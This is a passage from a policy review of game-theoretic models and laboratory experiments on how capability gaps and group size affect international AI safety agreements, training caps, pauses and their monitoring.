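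*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large profits, and proposes that it take effect only when all competitors have signed. Each firm must then choose between a pledge that binds everyone and no pledge at all, so none can free ride on the others. Governments could attach the same condition to a training cap. This would suit an agreement among a handful of states with frontier developers, but in a treaty with a hundred members it would give a veto to countries whose participation hardly affects the danger. The drafters of a treaty that large would do better to require only the signatures of states able to exceed the cap.

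### AI safety as a public good

According to Blomquist and colleagues, treating AI safety as a global public good implies that the knowledge and practices that make AI safe should be open to everyone, whether or not they contributed. This helps explain why firms spend too little on safety, since they pay for the precautions themselves while much of the benefit goes to others.

A great power that would provide safety by itself belongs to what the economist Mancur Olson called a *privileged group*. It might write and enforce safety standards mainly to serve its own interests. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if great powers act separately, their decisions may also intensify the race between them, which would reduce the safety that distant followers were counting on.

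Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and countries that mainly use it leaves decisions about safety to a few governments. They want broad cooperation that doesn't make the leading developers less accountable. A distant follower can fairly argue on this basis that it shouldn't carry a heavy burden for a danger that others create, but the governments that do carry the burden usually expect to write the rules.

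Some of the benefits reserved for members become scarcer as membership grows. The specialists who know how to examine an unreleased model have limited time, so each new member that needs their help leaves less time for the others.

A state that cares about relative gains then has two reasons to keep newcomers out. They use up scarce help, and they may gain more than it does, even after they contribute their share. The follower in the table loses none of its 3 points when the three outsiders join, but it would still rather they stayed out. A close follower inside a testing club might oppose admitting a regional rival for the same reason, even if the leader were happy to let the rival in.

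### Why a dominant leader may attract fewer contributors

States also differ greatly in size, which a count of members leaves out. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a group of states of different sizes that produce a public good year after year. The largest state chooses which others to include and sets one level of effort for every member, though a larger state's effort produces more. If a member fails to contribute, all members stop contributing for a fixed number of periods and then resume.

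A state contributes only if its size, w, meets this condition:

w ≥ [(1 − δᵀ⁺¹)aᶜ⁻ᵇ − (δ − δᵀ⁺¹)(C + h)] / (1 − δ)

Here a is the effort the leader demands, h is the leader's size, C is the combined size of the other members, T is the length of the punishment, and δ is the weight states give to the next period's payoffs. The exponents b and c describe how quickly output and costs rise with effort, with c larger than b. If the leader demands more effort, the right-hand side rises and the smallest members drop out. A small state bears the same cost as a large one, but its contribution adds almost nothing to the good it enjoys.

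In one numerical example, the leader has a size of 0.86 and the other five states have sizes of 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85. To keep all five as members, the leader can demand an effort of at most 13.89. If it lets the smallest state leave, it can demand 14.98, and the group's output rises from 23.79 to 25.12. The leader's payoff rises only from 7.955 to 7.958, but that is enough for it to prefer the smaller group. The smallest state gains far more than the leader, because it enjoys the whole output of 25.12 without contributing. That is about three times what it would have received as a member.

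Stone and colleagues also simulated thousands of worlds with different mixtures of large and small states. In worlds with many small states, increasing the leader's size from about a third of the other states' combined size to half raised the effort it demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 and reduced the members' share of the other states' combined size from 44% to 32%. In worlds with fewer and more equal states, that share fell only from 62% to 54%. Participation generally increases when the leader becomes weaker.

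Large leaders attract fewer contributors partly because they can't credibly threaten to stop contributing. The larger the leader, the more it gains from its own contribution, and the less willing it is to stop in order to punish a small state. In the early Cold War, the United States gave foreign aid almost alone. It could credibly make its aid depend on its allies' aid only after their economies had grown relative to its own. Similarly, the US government has good reasons of its own to test whether an American model can break into American power stations, so it could hardly threaten to stop testing because a small country refused to help.

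The leader can respond to free riding in two ways. It can spend resources to exclude states that don't contribute, and in the model every state then joins. Exclusion becomes more attractive as the leader gets larger. The leader can also fund an institution that identifies free riders sooner, which makes the group both larger and more demanding. With AI, the leader might exclude free riders by showing unreleased models only to governments that help test them, or it might fund a joint inspectorate to identify them.

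The model leaves out relative gains, so it is of little use for predicting whether China would accept terms that favoured the United States. It is more useful for distant followers, as long as "size" means the ability to contribute to AI safety. If so, a growing American lead should produce more demanding cooperation among fewer states, and a shrinking lead less demanding cooperation among more states. Stone and colleagues had not yet tested their prediction that stronger leaders demand more of their partners.

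The trade-off between a large membership and demanding terms also depends on requiring the same effort from every member. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that quotas tailored to each country could bring every state in, but they consider this unrealistic because most agreements apply general rules and bargaining over individual quotas is slow. An AI agreement might escape the trade-off more easily than most, because even a uniform training cap requires almost no effort from a country without frontier developers, and members could base each country's testing duties on how many models its developers release.

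### How many developers are racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) studies the effect of the number of competing AI teams, using a model that doesn't include a treaty. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. *Enmity*, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

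If the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. Its level of safety is the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With more teams in the race, the second is likely to be closer behind. When μ is no larger than e, the probability of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ / [e(n + 1)]

If μ and e are both 1, the probability rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, it rises from 50% to 80%. The inputs are arbitrary, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

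Adding teams can make the race safer. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and capability ranges up to six times the advantage a team could get by dropping all its precautions. The probability of disaster is then about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In the version where everyone's capability is public, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 among five teams lowers the probability of disaster from 83% to 67%. Removing three of the teams would lower it by about as much. An agreement that made developers less afraid of one another's success could therefore help even if they all stayed in the race.

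Since these results concern racers, they give no reason to keep distant followers out of an agreement. Adding a hundred signatories without frontier developers would not change n, the number of racers. But if members offer those states a large supply of advanced chips in return for joining, the agreement may turn a bystander into a competitor, which increases the danger in most versions of the model. Offering access to finished models or a share of the income would carry less of this risk.

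The model is a limited guide to lagging states. All the teams draw their capabilities from the same range, so none starts out behind. The teams also can't make promises to one another, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements might let them take more precautions.

### Two leading states, five, or many followers

The fear that a rival will gain more from an agreement should be strongest when only two states lead in AI, because each has only one rival that matters. Theory predicts that the two will find it hard to agree on anything that could change the gap between them. It also predicts that any deal they reach will be easier to enforce than one with more members, because each knows whom to blame for a violation and can retaliate without hurting anyone else in the deal. They are most likely to agree on subjects where neither expects to gain an advantage, such as warnings about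 models that escape their developers' control. Other states would still matter to a cap on training if they could supply chips or host data centres for someone trying to evade it.

With five leading states of similar strength, a government that refused to exchange test results with one rival would risk losing ground to the other three. Fear of relative gains should therefore prevent fewer exchanges between pairs of states. A common cap would probably be harder to agree on and maintain than one between two states, since five governments would have to settle on one set of terms and watch one another's developers. The race would usually be more dangerous too, which would give all five a stronger reason to want a cap. Theory alone isn't enough to predict how these effects add up, although laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes can separate some of them.

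Distant followers have little reason to worry about a slightly longer American lead, and they have an incentive to let others pay for testing and inspection. Theory predicts that many will sign agreements that require little of them, but that far fewer will pay for testing institutes or inspectors unless contributors receive a benefit that outsiders can't get. An agreement that needs their money or specialists must either offer such a benefit or require no more from each country than its own contribution is worth to that country.

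## Models of an AI leader and a lagging rival

Theory predicts the most trouble between a leader and a single rival that might overtake it. Some models of an AI race leave out the gap between the two. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), for example, gives both states identical payoffs and describes the race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. But a lagging state that holds back may lose its chance to catch up, and a leader that holds back may give up a win. Models that include the gap therefore have to account for what each side would want in return for holding back.

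### Technology in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies a bargain in which the follower stops pursuing the most powerful kind of AI and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. The bargain's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

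In the model, two states accumulate discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery produces income from then on. The states split the income from discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps all the income from those only it has. One future discovery will be *transformative AI*, but nobody knows which one. It gives the state that makes it a lasting benefit and imposes a lasting loss on the other.

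Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the transformative discovery for itself. The follower gives up any chance of winning the race but saves the cost of research. Both states suffer fewer accidents because the leader has already tested everything it shares. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

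The leader could offer money instead. If it pays everything in advance, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments run into the problem Fearon raised, because a follower that does no research and receives no technology eventually becomes too weak to punish a leader that stops paying. Suppose the leader would stop once it was ten discoveries ahead. Knowing this, the follower would resume racing at a gap of nine. The leader would expect that and stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the first day, so neither state signs.

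Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the gap from widening. The follower's threat to resume racing stays as strong as it was at the start, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that technology works and money fails mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. They also find cases in which only money works.

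In the main numerical example, the winner of the race gains 1 point in every later period and the loser loses 4. Whether the bargain holds depends on how many discoveries separate the two states.

| Gap | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would keep racing | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would stop | Bargain holds |
| 3 or more | Would withhold | Would stop | Race |

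At a gap of one, the follower's chance of winning is too high to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. If the penalty for losing is only 1 point a period instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap. The follower would accept it, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything.

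A large gap can end the race without any bargain if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but in the example they are valuable enough that the follower keeps researching even though it can't win. A hopelessly distant follower gives up 1 point for each period of research and loses an expected 0.25 points to accidents. In return, it gets a 40% chance of a discovery that yields 0.45 points a period forever. At the example's discount rate, that chance is worth about 3.4 points. If discoveries were a third as valuable, the chance would be worth about 1.1 points, less than the 1.25 points the follower expects to lose, and it would drop out. AI in 2026 looks more like the original example. Mistral trains models that people use, although it has little prospect of overtaking the American developers.

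In an intermediate case, the two states reach a bargain however large the gap between them. Accidents are harmful enough, compared with the value of discoveries, that the leader will share its technology just to keep the follower from experimenting.

In two versions of Stafford and Trager's model, the bargain survives imperfect verification for some parameter values. In one, the follower can research in secret until an accident reveals the work. In the other, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule. Each version hides the conduct of only one side.

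Deciding what to share is a harder problem. In the model, every shared discovery moves the follower a step closer to transformative AI. The leader accepts this because it advances at the same pace. Stafford and Trager don't work out how governments would measure these steps, but they suggest that the leader could release all its research up to a certain date. China is about seven months behind, so the offer would be worth little unless that date were very recent.

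### A follower that gambles

A follower that stays in the race must also decide how careful to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a GovAI working paper, examines when a state will deploy a technology before learning to control it.

Each of the two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level in any period. It then chooses whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Knowledge reduces this risk, so a state at level 2 can match the best that a state at level 1 can do with less risk, and a state at level 3 can deploy with none. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is the enmity between the two states.

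Suppose a follower at level 1 expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 3% chance of winning. These odds fit one of the paper's examples. With an enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and one attempt is worth −0.884, so the follower deploys, even though disaster is much more likely than victory. With an enmity of 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and an attempt is worth −0.54, so it waits. If it could first catch up with the leader, an equally powerful attempt would carry only a 1% risk of disaster.

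A hostile follower with fairly effective technology can therefore be more dangerous while it trails than after it catches up. The leader may respond by taking more risks too, to win before the follower causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up.

Stafford and colleagues caution against taking this as a reason to help one side or the other, and think it may be better to reduce the enmity between them. The result also suggests that an AI agreement that keeps a capable rival a short distance behind for years could prolong the most dangerous stage of the race, unless it also prevents hasty deployment.

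Better safety methods can make a disaster more likely in this model. For example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can settle into a safer pattern in which neither deploys anything while one is behind. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would end that restraint and raise the overall chance of disaster. Governments that share safety findings would have to consider whether a partial fix might encourage a rival to deploy a system it had held back as too risky.

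The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can be used to compare a gap with a tie but not to find how many months' gap is most dangerous. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, and real governments might end up in a worse one.

### When rivals can see how close they are

One effect of shared testing would be to tell each state how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine whether that knowledge makes a race safer. They start from the model of Armstrong and colleagues but add luck, so the team with the best performance doesn't always win. A state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability

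1 / [1 + exp(−md)]

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. A race is decisive when everyone knows what to build and the state with slightly more resources will get there first. It is indecisive when nobody knows which line of research will work.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. States take fewer risks when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to get ahead when they discover they are close.

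If the race is extremely decisive and both states know the size of the leader's lead, the leader's safety still equals its lead divided by enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' rule. When enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 or more allows complete safety, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance. For one set of inputs, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than secrecy does when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6.

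A joint test that showed China was far behind should therefore make both governments more careful. If it showed the two countries were level, it might make them less careful, but only if both believed that a tiny lead would decide the race.

States can also be wrong about the gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster. When it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had demonstrated a real lead. They give one historical case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or secret capabilities, which illustrates the model but doesn't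 test it.

The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, each chooses a level of safety 45% lower if both states' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count. This applies to AI if a follower's unfinished system could escape its developers' control. Even a leader that was sure to win would then have a reason to want the follower in a safety agreement.

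### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Governments may have to choose whether to race at all, which is a cruder choice than how careful to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 point and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the winner takes everything if W is 1. A catastrophe is worth −C.

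The follower pauses alongside a paused leader if

C ≥ W[1 − exp(−B)]P / (1 − s) − 1

where P is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, and B is 1 − s divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A stronger leader makes P larger, so the follower needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause.

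The leader's choices depend on similar conditions, and the two sets of conditions together produce four outcomes. The figures below are the costs of catastrophe at which each outcome occurs if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1, one of the cases Roussel and colleagues examine.

| Outcome | Equal rivals | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
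| Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its own chance from 10% to 33% by racing. It does so, accepting a 5% chance that it wins and then loses control. The leader knows this and still pauses, because it remains the favourite and avoids the risk from its own system. Pausing is worth about 0.57 of a safe win to the leader, against 0.47 for racing. The leader's restraint therefore gives the follower a chance to gain ground and doesn't persuade it to hold back.

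If a safe loser kept 30% of the prize, the follower would pause once the loss from a catastrophe reached 2.3, instead of 3.7. A credible promise to share benefits could therefore turn this outcome into a mutual pause, at least if the follower's fear of catastrophe is already near the threshold.

Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so in this model more dangerous racing is always faster. A paused leader can still win, so a pause in the model is not a complete stop. If pausing meant halting all work, the leader would give up much more and might not pause alone.

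### The price of entry

The two states in that model choose separately, without signing anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware that could make AI chips prove or enforce compliance with agreed rules, consider whether rivals would enter a treaty and stay in it. They set the value of a treaty at 1 point for each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A state prefers the treaty if

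value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1

Suppose a treaty is worth 1 point to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5 points, and losing is worth nothing. The race also carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both states with nothing. A state then prefers the treaty unless its chance of winning is above about 74%. Two equal rivals would both sign. A leader with an 80% chance would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 points to it, slightly more than the treaty.

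Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make up the difference. With a 20% chance of winning, the follower expects only 0.27 points from a race, so it could give the leader 0.08 points and still gain a great deal from the treaty. It might, for example, accept a smaller share of the permitted computing power or more inspections than the leader. This reverses the usual idea of benefit sharing, in which the leader gives benefits to the follower. If the risk of catastrophe were 17% instead of 10%, the leader would sign without any concession.

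The follower's eagerness for a treaty comes partly from the assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, with both valued at 0. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth more than 0, both sides would find racing more attractive and the treaty less attractive.

### How long a pause could hold

Even if both states sign, their reasons for complying may weaken. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, in which both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it catches up, so at the start of the pause it would need 12 months, not six, to overtake a leader that stood still.

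Each state gets 2.5 points from a pause that both respect (C) and 1 point from a race (R). A state that cheats without a response in time gets 3.2 points (T), and its victim gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other state restarts its programme and both end up in the race. Both states must also pay for the inspections. The pause can hold if

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

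where w is the number of months available to discover a violation and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the amount of monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable, and the right side is the most that a state is willing to pay for.

At the start of the pause, monitoring that would catch about 32% of violations in time is enough for the pause to hold. But both states continue to install chips, so a secret programme would progress faster in the second year than in the first. After 24 months, the follower could overtake the leader in 5.7 months instead of 12, although the visible gap would not have changed. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. If both states commit to the same amount of safety research, the pause can hold for 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can hold for 31.8.

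A stronger follower leaves less time. If it has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the pause never becomes workable at the original cost of monitoring. The pause would be workable at the start only if such a follower were at least 11.6 months behind, compared with 4.9 months for a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power. Limits on the follower's chips may therefore make a pause easier to maintain, though they also make a pause less attractive to the follower.

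If the follower expects the leader to win 55%, rather than half, of the control over AI in a race, the pause can hold for only 10.8 months. The pause preserves each state's share, so a follower with a smaller share has less to gain from complying and more to gain from cheating.

Gan counts a follower's cheating as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. That threshold may be too low. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months of the planned pause, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower therefore benefits from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead before then.

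### Which side a wider gap makes reluctant

A wider gap tends to make one side more willing to join an agreement and the other less willing. The models differ on which side becomes more willing, mostly because the modeled agreements affect the leader's advantage differently.

| Model | Follower, as the gap widens | Leader, as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | More willing to stop racing | Less willing to share technology |
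| Aarne and Petrie | Gains more from a treaty | Less willing to sign |
| Roussel and colleagues | Less willing to pause | More willing to pause |
| Gan | Needs longer to overtake, so cheating pays less | Has longer to respond to cheating |

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader gives the follower technology in exchange for restraint, and in Aarne and Petrie's treaty both sides get the same value however unequal they were before. In both cases, a leader with a long lead gives up the most. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is still the most likely to win after a pause, so a strong leader loses little by pausing and a weak follower gains little. Gan's pause also preserves the leader's advantage, and a follower that expects a smaller share of control is more tempted to cheat. That effect is separate from the extra time that a longer lead gives the leader.

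A lagging state should consider both the size of the gap and how an agreement would change it. The longer the American lead, the more reason China would have to refuse a training cap that merely preserved it, and the more reason the United States would have to refuse a deal that shared its technology. If the lead grows, as Tom's Hardware expects, China may still be able to get a pause but no longer get much in return for agreeing to one.

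The models also give conflicting results for close races. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower one discovery behind won't accept the bargain, and in Gan's, near-equal rivals have too little time to catch each other cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model, equal rivals are the most likely to sign, because neither can count on winning. The results conflict partly because Aarne and Petrie assume that monitoring is quick enough to keep a cheat's advantage small, while Gan calculates what such monitoring would cost.

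Whether a capable rival is more dangerous just behind the leader or level with it depends on how much a small lead in AI is worth, which is also the main dispute over relative gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when a small lead is decisive, states that know they are level take the greatest risks, because each can gain a great deal by giving up a little safety. Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile follower may become more cautious when it draws level. In their model, a slight lead does not automatically win the race, and catching up teaches the follower to use the technology more safely.

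### Inputs nobody has measured

Researchers have estimated the capability gap, but not in the models' units. In Stafford and Trager's example, a discovery takes the leader 2.5 periods on average, so the gap of two discoveries at which the bargain holds is about five periods of work. If a period is a month, the gap is five months, close to the current American lead, but the example's discount rate would then mean that governments value a benefit a year away at only 54% of its value today. If a period is a year, the discount rate is more plausible, but the gap is five years. A government can't tell from benchmark scores whether it is in the range where a bargain is possible.

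No one has measured how much a government would value winning, how bad it would find losing, or how decisive a small lead would be, so researchers choose these values themselves. Gan writes that no evidence guides two of the main inputs, the value a state places on survival and the extra value it places on control. The cost of monitoring is also illustrative, and doubling it would rule out Gan's pause from the first day.

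Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are judgements, and small differences between them can change whether a state would join an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse the treaty if the risk were 15%, Roussel and colleagues' figure, but accept it at 17%. In Gan's model, more danger can make an agreement harder to start. If an unrestrained race carries an 80% risk, a paused leader that discovered cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower would know this, so inspections could not deter it from cheating. The pause could hold only from about month 6 to month 10, after safety research had made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to restart it to be believable. If the risk is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but both states would gain so little from the pause that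 they would stop paying for inspections almost at once.

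## Experiments on group size and concern for relative gains

Nobody has measured how much a rival's gain or the number of members affects governments' decisions about joining an AI treaty. Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices among students, members of the public and some policy makers, using surveys about trade and games about markets and shared funds.

### Two firms and four

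Experiments on oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, create a temptation much like the one states would face under a training cap. Students play rival firms and decide how much to produce. If they all hold back, the price rises and everyone earns more, but each firm can earn still more by producing extra while the others hold back. In most of these experiments the players can't communicate. When they hold back anyway, economists call it *tacit collusion*, which is a form of cooperation among the firms even though it harms customers.

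In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied markets of two to five firms and found that pairs held back output more than groups of four did. Playing for longer doesn't seem to change this. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to hold back, but no group of four did so permanently.

The evidence that two firms collude more than larger groups is stronger than the evidence that three collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 participants. They found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. But Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, used the same kinds of evidence and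 found markets of three and four firms equally competitive.

At face value, these results favour a treaty between the United States and China over one that includes a third or fourth AI power, but experiments on larger groups seem to support the broader treaty.

### Groups of up to a hundred

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students from economics classes, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each experiment usually had ten rounds, and every student received 50 tokens per round. A token that a student kept was worth 1 cent. In one version, a token given to a common fund paid 0.3 cents to every member of the group, including the giver, so giving it cost the giver 0.7 cents. Most of the students earned extra credit in their course instead of cash.

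Groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 when each token given paid every member 0.30 cents, even though economists had widely assumed that free riding gets worse as groups grow. At 0.75 cents, group size made no discernible difference.

Even the groups of 100 gave only 30% to 40% of their tokens in the later rounds, and nearly two-fifths of their members gave nothing in the last round. Some of this was due to absence, because students had several days to log in for each round and the software treated anyone who missed the deadline as having kept everything. Absence doesn't explain why large groups did better, though. Three groups of 40 who played for cash in a single sitting gave even more than the groups who played for credit.

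In groups of 40 where a token paid each member only 0.03 cents, contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had found the same pattern in smaller groups. Increasing group size from 4 to 10 reduced contributions only when it also reduced each member's return from a token.

### What each member stands to lose

The results of the two sets of experiments conflict mainly because adding players changed the incentives in opposite directions. Suppose every student in the common-fund game is giving all 50 tokens, and one stops. That student gains at once but loses in every later round if the others stop in response. The payoffs in the experiments imply the following gains and losses.

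| Group size | Return to each member from a 1-cent token | Gain in the round the student stops | Loss in each later round if everyone stops | What groups gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 cents | 35 cents | 10 cents | Less |
| 10 | 0.30 cents | 35 cents | $1.00 | Less |
| 40 | 0.30 cents | 35 cents | $5.50 | More |
| 100 | 0.30 cents | 35 cents | $14.50 | More |
| 40 | 0.03 cents | 48.5 cents | 10 cents | Fell sharply |

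With the return fixed at 0.30 cents, a larger group has far more to lose from a collapse, while the temptation stays the same. The group of 40 with a return of 0.03 cents has as little to lose as the group of four, and the two behaved similarly. One student's decision is unlikely to cause a collapse in a group of 100, so the deterrent is weaker than these figures imply. Isaac and colleagues suggest another reason larger groups gave more, which is that each partner has to give less for a student to break even. At a return of 0.30, a student who gives a token breaks even if each of three partners gives 0.78 tokens, or if each of 99 partners gives 0.02. Neither account explains why group size stopped mattering at a return of 0.75.

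Adding firms to an ordinary market has the opposite effect. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2022) starts from a market in which a firm that makes one unit less raises the price by 1 for all firms. If two firms are cooperating, the other sells 20 units, so it gains 20, but if four are cooperating, each of the others sells only 10 and gains 10.

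Cheating also becomes more tempting as the group grows. Before any rescaling of the payoffs, a firm with one rival gains 100 by cheating and loses 89 in each later round if cooperation ends. A firm with three rivals gains 225 and loses 144. By the same reasoning as for a training cap between two states, the first firm keeps cooperating if it values the next round at at least 53% of the present one, while the second must value it at 61% or more.

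Hanaki and Masiliūnas tested whether these incentives, rather than the number of firms, caused the familiar result. They recruited 360 participants, who each played 20 rounds. Some played the ordinary game in markets of two or four firms. Others played in markets of two, three or four firms, but their profits depended on the average output of their rivals instead of the total. This kept the payoff from cheating the same in all three market sizes, and likewise the payoff from cooperating.

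In the ordinary game, pairs produced 1.02 times the amount that standard theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four produced 1.30 times that amount. In the adjusted game the ratios were 0.98 for two firms, 0.99 for three and 1.00 for four, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The adjusted game also offered a narrower range of choices with different numbering, so the experiment can't separate the effect of incentives from the effect of layout. Layout did matter, since reversing the numbers on the choices shifted behaviour more than adding firms did. Pairs in the adjusted game also varied more than larger groups, making more very cooperative choices and more very competitive ones. The outcomes of a two-state treaty might likewise vary more than those of a larger one, though 48 pairs of students are weak evidence for that.

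These experiments suggest that the effect of enlarging an AI agreement depends on how a new member changes the existing members' incentives. Published test results resemble the common fund with a fixed return, so a larger testing network need not make each member contribute less. Where members compete for scarce specialists, the experiments suggest that each will put in less effort as others join. A training cap looks more like the ordinary market, at least if a state that cheats can overtake several restrained rivals at once.

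Many states far behind in AI are like the students with a return of 0.03, in that their own testing adds little to the safety they enjoy. The comparison is loose, because every student had the same 50 tokens, whereas Stone and colleagues' model suggests that differences in size are a large part of the problem.

The number of rounds also matters. In two cash experiments with groups of ten that lasted 40 rounds, contributions began at 57.5% and fell to 6.8% by the end. In one that lasted 60 rounds, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. Contributions fell more slowly in the longer game, which fits the institutionalist argument that a long future supports cooperation. This also suggests that an AI agreement with a fixed end date would lose support as the date approached.

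### When the members can talk

States negotiate openly, which students in most oligopoly experiments can't do. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, let some groups communicate and found that talking raised profits for any number of firms, though the benefit didn't rise or fall steadily as that number grew.

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets of two, four and six firms with and without written messages. Pairs found it easier than larger groups to limit competition without messages. They point out that such firms may have less reason to form a cartel, since they already earn high profits without one. Two AI leaders that were already restraining themselves informally might likewise see little need for a treaty, so its absence wouldn't prove that cooperation had failed.

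Real cartels have more members than the groups that cooperate tacitly in laboratories. According to Davies and Olczak (2008), prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes. Prosecutors may catch large cartels more often than small ones, because more people know the secret, so six is probably too high for cartels in general. Still, this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperation among rivals ends at three.

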